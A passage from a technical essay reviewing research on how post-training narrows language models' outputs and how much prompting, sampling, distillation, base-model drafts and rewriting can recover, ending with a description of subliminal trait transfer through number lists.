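| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 90% | 87% |

The base models completed sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is", while the post-trained models answered in a chat. The prompt format does not explain the difference in results, because the post-trained Gemma 3 27B did no better (58%) when it completed the same sentences. A base model's more varied guesses could raise the "any answer" figures by luck, but they would not make its most common answer correct more often.

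The full system covered six kinds of fact, and the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored higher than the post-trained version on all of them. The gap was widest for areas, where the base version scored 0.82 out of 1 and the post-trained version 0.62. There was almost no gap for countries that share a border (0.96 and 0.95). Countries and their neighbours appear together in many texts, so perhaps post-training mostly affects facts that a model learned less firmly.

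For exact numbers, the loss of valid answers can be severe. The loss also depends heavily on how the developer trained the model, since Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 differ so much at the same size. The study does not show which stage of post-training is responsible.

Khalil and Mourad write that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned", but their test cannot show that. An answer that still had a 2% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all twelve samples almost four times out of five. Elsewhere they describe the facts as extremely rare in the post-trained model's output, which fits the evidence better.

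*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) gives some reason to think that such facts survive. After SFT on a specialist subject, a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. If SFT had erased a third of what the model knew, those scores should have fallen too. However, the tests cover different facts, and the model was trained on a narrow subject with no approval reward, so the result is suggestive at best for ordinary chatbots.

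These comparisons suggest that post-training makes some facts harder to recall without removing them from the weights. A model that can no longer recall an area may well still recognise it, which would explain how Du and colleagues could find near-identical maps while Gemma 3 showed large losses. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to apply the *Inside-Out* procedure to both versions of Gemma 3, using the areas that only the base version recalled.

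### Collecting facts by the million

These tests all start with a list of questions, so they cannot reveal knowledge that nobody thought to ask about. GPTKB, a project to turn a model's knowledge into a database, tries to avoid this problem by basing each new question on the previous answer.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method. A program prompts the model for facts about one subject, as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". The model then picks out the named things in its answers, and the program prompts it for facts about each one. The first large run started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, and used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. It stopped ten steps from Bush, after 27 hours and $3,500, with 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got about 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for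 $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which identifies names that refer to the same thing, contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects.

At temperature 0, the program picks the most likely token at every step, so each triple came from the model's default answer to some prompt. Although one such answer may contain very little of a model's knowledge, the answers to millions of specific questions contain a great deal, even when a post-trained model gives only one answer to each. This weakens the idea that default outputs contain only a small part of what a model knows.

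A triple may be false, though, and the project's first paper, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), describes its subject as what models "know (or believe)". It also warns that a different prompt would produce a different database, so the method can only set a lower bound on what a model knows. No one has a complete list of GPT-4.1's knowledge to compare with the 100 million triples, and the method would miss hidden answers like those in *Inside-Out*.

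### Problems solved in many attempts

Skills raise the same issue as facts. A model may solve a problem only once in a hundred attempts, and training may make success more or less common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct.

Which model scores higher can depend entirely on k, the number of attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the expected score from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it lowers the score from nearly 100% to about 51%, because the trained model will almost certainly fail the second problem every time.

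Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar tests on programming and on problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

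Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' advantage. The researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. At least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Lucky guesses are even less likely to succeed in programming, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

The reward in these experiments was 1 if a program accepted the final answer and 0 if it did not. Unlike a reward for approval, it did not depend on tone, clarity or familiarity, so raters' tastes cannot explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured. One likely cause is that the model almost never solves some hard problems, so training has almost no successes to reinforce on them, while training on easier problems still changes how the model approaches the hard ones. Approval training could have the same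 effect and add typicality bias, but Yue and colleagues did not test this.

Yue and colleagues' broader claim, that this kind of reinforcement learning gives a model no abilities its base version lacked, is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base version if it follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods and left open whether much more training would change the result. Their narrower finding, that training can make correct solutions disappear even from hundreds of samples, matters more for premise 2. A curriculum could add new skills and still make some of the base model's correct solutions disappear in this way.

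If the missing solutions have only become less likely, more randomness should bring them back. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model at every number of attempts. Their sampling method also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability, so no number of samples could have produced a solution that depended on one of those tokens.

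## What prompting and sampling can bring back

Yue and colleagues recovered few of the missing solutions by adding randomness. A developer can also change the prompt. If the model still writes a geometric proof when asked for one, narrowing affects only its default behaviour, and anyone collecting training data could avoid much of the loss by writing better prompts.

Steerability is how well a model follows an instruction to depart from its default. A model can have a very narrow default and still be fully steerable. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches to a vegan one when it learns that the user is vegan.

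### Raising the temperature

Typicality bias has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature might counteract this, but it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects. Validity is the total probability that a model gives to valid answers. Diversity is the effective number of valid answers the model gives, divided by the number that exist. A model that named all fifty US states equally often would have a diversity of 1, and one that always said "California" would have 0.02.

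Part of the problem is that probabilities fall steeply over the first few tokens and then level off into a tail of many thousands, each negligible on its own. Suppose the ten most likely tokens at some step are the only valid ones, and each token is 63% as likely as the one before it. The valid tokens then have 99% of the probability, but their effective number is only 5.6. A higher temperature brings that number closer to ten but also moves probability to the invalid tokens.

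These losses multiply over the length of an answer. After ten such steps, 90% of the answers would still be valid, but diversity would be about 0.3%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for distributions that decay at a constant rate. A model that hardly ever makes an error loses at least about half of its possible diversity at every step where more than one token is valid.

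They tested this by asking Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for two, three or four random digits, a task where every valid answer is known. At a given level of validity, the model lost more diversity as the sequences got longer. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more likely, but it also increased the share of invalid output.

The usual way to avoid bad tokens is to discard the least likely ones before sampling, which works only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. In one test, researchers took a story that began with "In", forced Qwen3.5-35B to continue with a chosen token, and let it finish. The token "Darth" ranked 35,007th and led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle, which an automated judge scored 10 out of 10. The token ranked 508th was a Chinese word that broke the opening sentence, and that story scored 5. Any rank cutoff that keeps "Darth" also keeps the Chinese word.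 The judge was a version of the same model, although it agreed with human labels about 81% of the time.

To estimate how much variety the cutoffs lose, the researchers sampled the first two tokens of each answer only from tokens that the judge's scores had marked as valid. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40. When at least 80% of the output had to be valid, the best ordinary cutoff reached 0.33 and temperature alone reached 0.25. The results varied widely between prompts, so the ranking is more informative than the exact gaps.

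Short, closed lists are easier to recover. When asked for a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the valid tokens above all others at every step. A sampler given only the number of valid tokens at each step could therefore produce every state equally often and nothing else. Ordinary sampling methods could not identify the cutoff between valid and invalid tokens.

The study does not determine how much of either problem comes from post-training, but it shows why temperature is a poor tool for recovering lost answers, whatever caused the loss.

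### Asking for many answers at once

A narrowed model asked for one country in North America may name the same one every time. If it is asked for all of them, even its default answer will be varied, because the model can condition on the names it has already written, and a list that repeated one country would be very unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling along with their account of typicality bias. The prompt asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. A developer can keep the whole list or use the stated probabilities to choose from it.

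Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the two kinds of request on Simple Questions, a set of 23 prompts with fixed lists of answers, such as the days of the week. They repeated each request until they had the required number of answers, then measured coverage, the share of valid answers that appeared at least once:

| Model and request | 1 answer | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
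|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, all answers | 6.1% | 48.0% | 88.6% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama 8B, all answers with probabilities | 6.1% | 48.0% | 89.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o, all answers | 6.1% | 48.2% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o, all answers with probabilities | 6.1% | 46.6% | 84.3% | 87.2% | 92.2% |

The 6.1% in the first column is probably the most that a single answer could score on average, because one correct answer covers only a seventh of the days of the week and a smaller share of any longer list. It is therefore not a sign of narrowing. The later columns are more informative. They show that both models could supply nearly all of these lists, and that most of the gain came within the first 50 answers.

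Adding probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also tried the original verbalized sampling format, which puts the instruction in a system prompt. With 50 answers, it covered 79.2% for Llama and 68.6% for GPT-4o, less than the plain request for all answers covered for either model. Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling over repeated requests for one answer may therefore come from asking for a list, and the probabilities may add little.

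Open-ended prompts are harder to score because nobody has a full list of, for example, funny jokes. For these, Liu and colleagues add up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divide by the highest possible total. On 92 such prompts, Llama scored 0.38% with one answer, 10.0% with 50 and 26.1% with 200. The score with 200 answers was about 69 times the score with one, and it was still rising. GPT-4o reached 24.8% with 200 answers, or 19.6% when it also had to give probabilities.

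Longer lists come at a cost in quality. This table shows the results for 50 answers per prompt on another set of open-ended requests, with a model chosen at random from 18 for each prompt:

| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

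Quality also fell from the beginning of a list to its end, and on the 92 prompts, listed answers were about two thirds shorter than answers given alone. A data producer could limit these losses by asking for a list of short ideas first and then requesting a full answer for each. Some of the apparent decline in quality may come from the scoring, because the reward model that graded the answers may share raters' typicality bias.

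Using several models helped only when the choice of model suited the prompt. The best single model scored 23.8% on the second set of requests. Picking the best of the 18 models for each prompt raised the score to 33.0%, but that requires sampling and scoring answers from all of them. A classifier that chose the model in advance reached 26.3%.

Liu and colleagues show that a post-trained model can produce far more than its repeated single answers suggest. They tested no base models, so their results do not show that a list recovers what post-training removed. A base model might have produced answers that appear on none of these lists.

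### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A complete list contains each item once, so the developer still has to decide how often each should appear in the training data. Suppose the developer wants 60% of a set of condolence letters to be gentle and 40% to be blunt. Small instruction-tuned models are bad at following these proportions when the prompt states them and asks for one letter at a time.

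In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Yet it could describe the distributions it failed to follow. In five of the six families of distributions they tested, it named the type and parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. This is a modest achievement, because the prompt states both, but it makes it unlikely that the model misread the request.

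Temperature cannot repair the coin, because heads would stay the likelier result at any setting.

Arabi and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.67 for the coin. They subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance. Over 100 distributions, the median error was 0.589 with ordinary sampling and 0.518 with verbalized sampling. Even when they used the right answer to choose the best temperature for each distribution, it was 0.478, only 19% lower than with ordinary sampling. The probabilities that the model wrote out under verbalized sampling were about as wrong as its samples. Larger untrained models did no better.

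Further training worked better. Arabi and colleagues used GRPO and set each answer's reward to twice its target probability minus twice its share of the other samples in the group. Suppose the target is an even split between *Moby-Dick* and *Lord Jim*, and 56 of 64 samples are *Moby-Dick* and 8 are *Lord Jim*. Each *Moby-Dick* gets a reward of −0.75 and each *Lord Jim* gets 0.78, so training makes *Lord Jim* more common until the two are about equal.

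After this training, the model gave heads a probability of 4.1%. Its median error on the 100 distributions fell to 0.376, although they all came from families absent from training. A separate training run on survey answers and coloured balls in an urn cut the error on new prompts of the same kinds by 80% to 92%. The method needs a finite set of possible answers and a known target for each, so it suits surveys much better than stories.

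Arabi and colleagues cite two studies that found evidence that post-training makes this mismatch worse, but their own experiments don't include a base model. A data producer can easily work around the problem by having an ordinary program choose "gentle" 60% of the time and "blunt" 40% of the time and put the chosen word in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to sample the style. This works as long as the model can still write in both styles.

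### When the model stops following instructions

Dierking and colleagues provide the main evidence that a model can lose this ability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, covering six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. For example, one asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of each dimension, then tested it on held-out questions, including some about work and family, topics they had excluded from training.

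They ran three tests on every question. In the default test, the prompt contained only the question. In the steering test, the prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to answer according to it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed this instruction for both sides. In the recognition test, the model was given a description of one side and had to choose which of the two answers expressed it. It passed only if it chose correctly for both sides.

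These are the averages for Llama 3.1, first after three passes of SFT on one-sided answers and then after further training on recognition questions alone:

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

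The model's default position shifted first, but its steerability soon fell too, to 27% after 48 training updates, roughly a tenth of the way through the first pass. By the end, the model chose the trained side on nearly every question, even when prompted to take the other.

A model's default can narrow without the model losing steerability. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default shifted almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty. Steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty, β = 2, but fell below 25% with the weakest, β = 0.05. The weaker setting is closer to normal practice if OpenAI's fine-tuning service follows the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1 reported by Slocum and colleagues.

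A model might ignore the instruction because training has suppressed the other answer or because the model can no longer recognize which answer that is. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Recognition training restored steerability after a few updates, including on work and family questions, even though it contained no instructions to take a side. The model's default mostly stayed the same.

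The quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had not erased what the model knew about the opposing values. But the recognition questions were worded much like the steering prompts and came with correct answers for both sides, so they may have taught the steering task almost directly. Dierking and colleagues do not claim to have shown that lost recognition causes lost steerability, and a smaller experiment with survey questions gives a reason to doubt it. After training toward one political group's answers, steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

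The losses were also much smaller when the model answered in its own words, which is what most data producers would collect. A judge rated how well these answers followed the instruction, from 1 for arguing the opposite side to 7 for following it fully. When the instruction was to argue the side that training had opposed, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. That is still above the neutral score of 4, so the model usually argued for the requested side, even though it almost never picked that side's answer from a pair. A student model trained on those essays would still be trained on the opposing view, though in a weaker form.

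The multiple-choice scores compare only the probabilities of the two answer letters, and some trained models gave both letters very little probability. In one set of RLHF runs, the two letters together had only 13% of the probability, so those scores deserve little weight. The SFT result is more reliable, because steerability was still no higher than 0.9% in the six runs where the two letters together had at least 80%. However, each setup had only one training run, so the random variation between runs is unknown.

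The most important limit is that every SFT example favoured the same side. Ordinary post-training mixes many tasks and values, so it would probably do less damage to any one of them. In the RLHF experiments, however, under the weakest KL penalty, reward models trained on labels that favoured one side only 75% of the time shifted the default about as far as those trained on unanimous labels. Dierking and colleagues also cite work by Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions on a broad set of tasks. The problem therefore probably exists in ordinary models, in a milder form.

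It is uncertain whether any of this applies to facts. Choosing the answer that fits a stated principle is a different task from recalling a name, and a model could get worse at one but not the other.

### What a data producer can recover by asking

Lost variety is easiest to recover when whoever is generating the outputs can name what is missing. Most of this variety is missing only from the default outputs, so someone who wants all fifty states, a blunt letter or the case against a policy can ask for each in its own prompt. This takes more prompts and some checking, because a model with heavily one-sided training may follow the instruction only partly.

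Asking for a list can also bring up answers that the producer could not have named. For example, a request for as many sea novels as possible may bring up *The Sea-Wolf* for someone who has never heard of it. However, each further batch contains more repeats and weaker items, and for an open-ended question the producer cannot know which answers never appeared.

Recovering other losses takes a specific cue from outside the model. If the prompts only ask for "a different proof", a student might never see the geometric one, because the model may offer a second algebraic proof instead. In *Inside-Out*, a thousand samples were not enough to recover the hidden facts, although a model could sometimes confirm a name that it would not write. A producer would need to get candidate names from a catalogue or another model, and some pipelines already use a base model to supply such material to a tuned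 one. Better wording may not recover the exact areas that Gemma 3 lost, because the prompts already asked for them.

Training methods that restore variety also depend on what the developer already knows. In the method that Dierking and colleagues propose, the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, an automated judge rates the stance of each answer, and training penalises the model for departing from that mix. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the model's answers closer to the chosen mix on one dimension while a reward pushed them toward one side of another dimension. Like the reward that Arabi and colleagues use, the method needs a target for every kind of answer. In both formulas, an answer that the developer leaves out has a target probability of zero, so training makes it even rarer.

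## How a later model learns from another model's outputs

The student model trains on the teacher's outputs, however well a developer prompts the teacher. According to premise 3, the student learns only what those samples contain. How much this limits what the student can learn depends partly on whether it trains on only the teacher's words or also on the probabilities the teacher sampled them from.

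### Samples and full probabilities

Lambert gives a formula for each kind of training. When the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, the loss at each position is −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over the whole vocabulary, where q(k) and p(k) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token k. When the student trains only on the teacher's samples, the loss is −log p(k) for the token k that the teacher generated, as in pretraining.

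In the textbook's "So long and thanks for" example, full probabilities give the student the exact probability of "that", 0.08. In a hundred samples, "that" would typically appear five to eleven times, so a student trained only on those samples could estimate its probability only roughly.

A finite sample can miss a rare answer entirely, even though sampling does not favour common answers on average. In the example of the four sea novels, *The Sea-Wolf* began with a 5% share, so 1,000 samples would contain it about 50 times. After typicality bias cut its share to 0.009%, 1,000 samples would contain it about 0.09 times on average, with only about an 8% chance of it appearing at all. A developer would need around 34,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

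Full probabilities would help with this, though less than one might expect. Suppose each answer is just a title. About 114 of the 1,000 answers would begin with "The", nearly all of them *The Old Man and the Sea*. In each of those, the teacher would assign a probability of about 0.08% to "Sea" as the word right after "The". The total weight on "Sea" would be 114 × 0.08%, or about 0.09, the same as the expected number of copies in the samples. The student would reliably receive that weight in tiny portions, instead of having an 8% chance of seeing a whole copy in the samples.

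But the student would not get the teacher's probabilities for what follows "The Sea" unless some answer continued that way. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would also recommend *The Sea-Wolf* just as rarely, so full probabilities preserve more detail about a narrow teacher without making the student any broader.

A teacher's probabilities can also reveal things about inputs the student was never trained on. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, gave points on a plane one of three labels at random and trained a small network, the teacher, to memorise them all. Because the labels were random, the teacher could only get them right by memorising them. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on only the labels got about 30% right, no better than guessing, while students trained on the teacher's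 probabilities got about 50%.

In a second experiment, a small transformer, the teacher, memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic but had not yet learned the rule behind them. Students with the same architecture were trained on the teacher's probabilities, flattened with a temperature of 10. With enough of this data, they correctly answered all the memorised sums held out of their training. They did no better than the teacher on sums it had not memorised, so they had copied its memory rather than learned the rule. At a temperature of 0.1, where the probabilities are close to plain labels, the choice of teacher made no difference.

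Premise 3 therefore fails for training on full probabilities, at least in small networks. Behrens and Zdeborová also report some transfer from a fine-tuned GPT-2, but it is unclear how far this extends to the facts a large model has learned.

Many developers cannot train this way. Lambert notes that the method often requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, and that developers of open models commonly train on text from closed models, which they can use only through an online service. Developers who control both models increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. Lambert's examples include Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, but not on kinds of answers it doesn't begin to write.

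### How often a student must see a fact

If a student model needs many examples to learn something, a single appearance in the training set is not enough. Researchers have mostly studied this in ordinary pretraining and have not found a fixed number of exposures that guarantees learning.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an early finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model can store roughly two bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could hold about two billion bits. This limits how many facts a model can learn but does not determine which ones it learns.

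How often a fact appears in the training text strongly affects whether a model learns it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the model was more likely to recall more frequent facts in every language tested, a pattern that emerged early in training and grew stronger. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different designs and sizes trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones. The choice of student model therefore matters most for the teacher's rare answers.

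*LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and tested it every 20,000 steps. It counted how many passages in each interval mentioned both the subject of a fact and the answer. The model newly learned about 8% of the facts with only one to ten such passages and forgot 5.2% of those with more than a thousand. It still did better overall on frequent facts, but the number of passages did not fully determine which facts it learned or retained.

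By this evidence, the 88 mentions of *The Sea-Wolf* in a million samples could teach a student that the book exists. But the same samples contain 879,000 mentions of *Moby-Dick*. *Predictable Confabulations* describes work by Yin and colleagues in which common knowledge suppressed the recall of related but rarer facts, an effect they call knowledge overshadowing. So the student might learn about *The Sea-Wolf* and still almost never mention it when asked for a sea novel.

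### Which questions the developer asks

The calculation for *The Sea-Wolf* assumes that the developer asks the same question a thousand times. With a budget of a million answers, a developer could ask 1,000 questions 1,000 times each. If the results for every question are like those for the one about sea novels, a teacher with an effective 1.5 answers per question would give about 1,500 different answers in total, and a teacher that had not narrowed, with 3.1, would give about 3,100. If the developer instead asked a million different questions once each, even the narrower teacher could give up to a million different answers.

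Narrowing is a twofold disadvantage here, while the choice of questions can make a difference of several hundredfold. For example, asking "Who wrote *The Sea-Wolf*?" is likely to bring up the book even if the teacher rarely recommends it. Real questions overlap, so the advantage of choosing them well would be smaller, but the 101 million statements that GPTKB drew from default answers show that it can be large.

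This only works if the questions are varied. Lambert notes that developers often have language models write new prompts from a few examples, and a narrowed model may write a narrow set of questions. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they had two versions of Llama 3.1 70B write 500 newsgroup messages and choose the topics themselves. The base version covered 19 of the 20 newsgroups, and the instruction-tuned version covered 14. If the researchers had named a newsgroup in each prompt, the tuned model would presumably have covered all 20. They did specify the category in another task, where they told the models which emails should be spam.

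### Drafts from a base model

Zhu and colleagues also tested Base-Refine (BARE), a method for getting variety when the developer can't list what is missing. A base model writes a draft after seeing three examples. An instruction-tuned model is then told to correct and improve the draft while keeping its basic idea.

The base model's draft school mathematics problems had an average embedding similarity of 0.313, compared with 0.421 for the tuned model's problems. The base model's drafts were more varied even though its temperature was lower (0.7 compared with 1.0). Refinement left the similarities almost unchanged. GPT-4o also produced varied problems, with an average similarity of 0.308, when prompted to write as a series of personas. According to Zhu and colleagues, though, the personas mostly changed the story around each problem, not the mathematics.

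They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 problems and solutions from each source, and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K:

| Source of the training problems | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.8% |
| Tuned Llama 70B | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Base Llama 70B | 22.5% |
| Tuned drafts, refined by tuned Llama 70B | 25.4% |
| Base drafts, refined by tuned Llama 70B | 29.8% |
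| Tuned drafts, refined by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base drafts, refined by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The paper's headline improvement of 101% compares a score of 35.8% with one of 17.8%. But training had made the student that scored 17.8% worse. The improvement over the untrained student is 64%.

Much of the gain comes from the second step. With tuned Llama 70B throughout, refinement alone raises accuracy by 7.6 points, and switching to base drafts adds another 4.4. With GPT-4o as the refiner, base drafts add 5.0. On a test of 500 problems, chance could explain a gap of that size in one comparison but is less likely to explain both. The paper also gives 32.8% in one place for the result listed here as 29.8%. If the higher figure is correct, base drafts contribute more.

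The method did not always help. With the 70B models, it failed to beat tuned data on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. On a programming task, the base drafts were less varied than the tuned ones because the base model copied phrases from its examples.

When it does work, a student model can learn from ideas that the tuned model would rarely have produced on its own. But the developer needs access to a base model, which companies with closed models seldom provide.

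### One teacher or several

A developer without a base model might use several tuned models instead. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* using Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people. They made new versions in which either one Llama model or four models from different companies wrote the answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version.

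One of their measures was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose between at each step. They had the original Llama models read the answers that each student wrote after training. A low score means that the student's text was easy for the original model to predict. These are the averages when the teachers were about the same size as the student:

| Who wrote the training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
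|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one Llama model made the students' answers more predictable, while training on four models made them less predictable. But using four teachers instead of one closed less than a tenth of the gap with human data. With four of the largest models as teachers, the 70B student reached 1.42, still far below 2.41.

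Students with four teachers also predicted human-written answers better than students with one teacher, and better than the original models did. So the four teachers' combined answers seem to have retained some knowledge of how people write that a single teacher's answers would not have supplied.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. When there was one teacher of the same size, the student learned from its own earlier answers, so it had little to learn. The four-teacher set introduced three unfamiliar models. Schaffelder and Gatt did not test whether a student trained on one unfamiliar teacher would have done just as well. Olmo 3 Think had two outside teachers and still lost most of its variety. Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to one particular model, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a wider range of ideas.

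### Rewriting a source document

In the cases so far, the facts in the teacher model's outputs came from its training, but when a developer asks it to rewrite a web page, they come from the page.

The post-trained Gemma 3 models mentioned earlier often failed to give the area of a place such as Vygozero. If a prompt contains a page that states the area, the model only has to copy the number, so the probability that it writes the right figure may be close to 1, although it would rarely have recalled the figure unaided. Its learned preferences still affect the style, and it may leave out details or introduce errors, but narrowing no longer determines which facts are available.

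*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared rewriting existing text with generating new text. The same Mistral model either rewrote pages from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, or wrote textbook chapters from keywords and outlines taken from those pages. For the chapters, the model had to supply most of the content. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the results and measured how well those models predicted held-out text from Wikipedia and 14 areas of writing.

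Models trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on the original web text, while models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse. Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss as models trained on web text alone, with one tenth to one fifth as much training. Models trained on one third textbooks and two thirds web text overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks did worse than those trained on web text alone.

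This fits the idea that free generation leaves out things that rewriting keeps. However, the test measured average prediction, not factual recall, and textbook chapters differ from web pages in style as well as content. The idea also fits less well with the paper's extrapolation that, with unlimited data and model size, even pure textbook data would lead to a lower loss than Common Crawl.

The textbook format is probably not the main problem. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and two universities, describes a system that gathers related source documents, plans a table of contents and writes a book whose sections draw on those sources. Training on these books gave a score 1.17 points higher than training on separate rewrites of documents from the same pool. The study focused mainly on how to organise the material, so it does not measure the value of the sources.

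If rewritten text gets its facts from the source, a more knowledgeable rewriter should add little. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found roughly this. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better training data than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb*, a company's account of its own data product, also reports that the quality of the rewriting model does not predict the quality of the data.

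Rewriting is compatible with premise 3, because the student may still learn only what the samples contain. But rewriting can put facts in the samples that the teacher never knew or would never have produced from memory.

### What old outputs can add

The same is true of many outputs that nobody generated for training. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern argues that such text is valuable to later models for several reasons, and narrowing affects these reasons differently.

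A model's outputs best preserve the facts that users supply. Writing a blog post from someone's private documents is like rewriting them, so the model's narrowness affects the wording more than the facts.

Outputs can also preserve training data that no longer exists, such as the books in GPT-3's deleted datasets. This benefit is much more vulnerable to narrowing. Information about an obscure book survives only if someone asked about it and the model answered correctly, and a model's typical answers to general questions would rarely mention it. The judgements of raters from 2020 are an exception, because a model trained on them expresses them in its typical answers. Narrowing therefore helps preserve a record of what the raters liked, even though it makes mentions of obscure books rarer.

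People add information when they choose among outputs. Gwern gives the example of picking one GPT-3 output from 1,024 candidates, which adds up to 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The choice adds that much only if the candidates differ in ways the person cares about. If the 1,024 outputs contain just two distinct ideas, choosing between the ideas conveys at most one bit, and the rest of the choice is about wording. Comments and corrections don't have this limit, because the person can write something that the model did not. Gwern considers corrections especially valuable.

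The last benefit is extra computation. Gwern argues that a later model can benefit from work an earlier one has already done, even though processing data cannot add information about its source (a theorem called the data processing inequality). Gwern's reason is that a real model never extracts everything from its data. In chess, for example, the rules already determine the best move, but working it out takes a lot of computation. A chess program can search through millions of positions to find a move, and a language model trained on its games can learn to play fairly well without searching.

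Narrowing does little harm when a tool does the searching, but more when the language model searches by writing many solutions and keeping the best. If every attempt follows the same wrong approach, choosing among them doesn't help. Yue and colleagues found that base models, given hundreds of attempts, succeeded where their trained versions did not. A developer who uses a trained model could lose those successes.

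### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all of these cases, the student learns things that are somewhere in the text, which is consistent with the word "only" in premise 3. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an exception, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a teacher model, in a prompt, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They train a student model on the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats. The student can then become much more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

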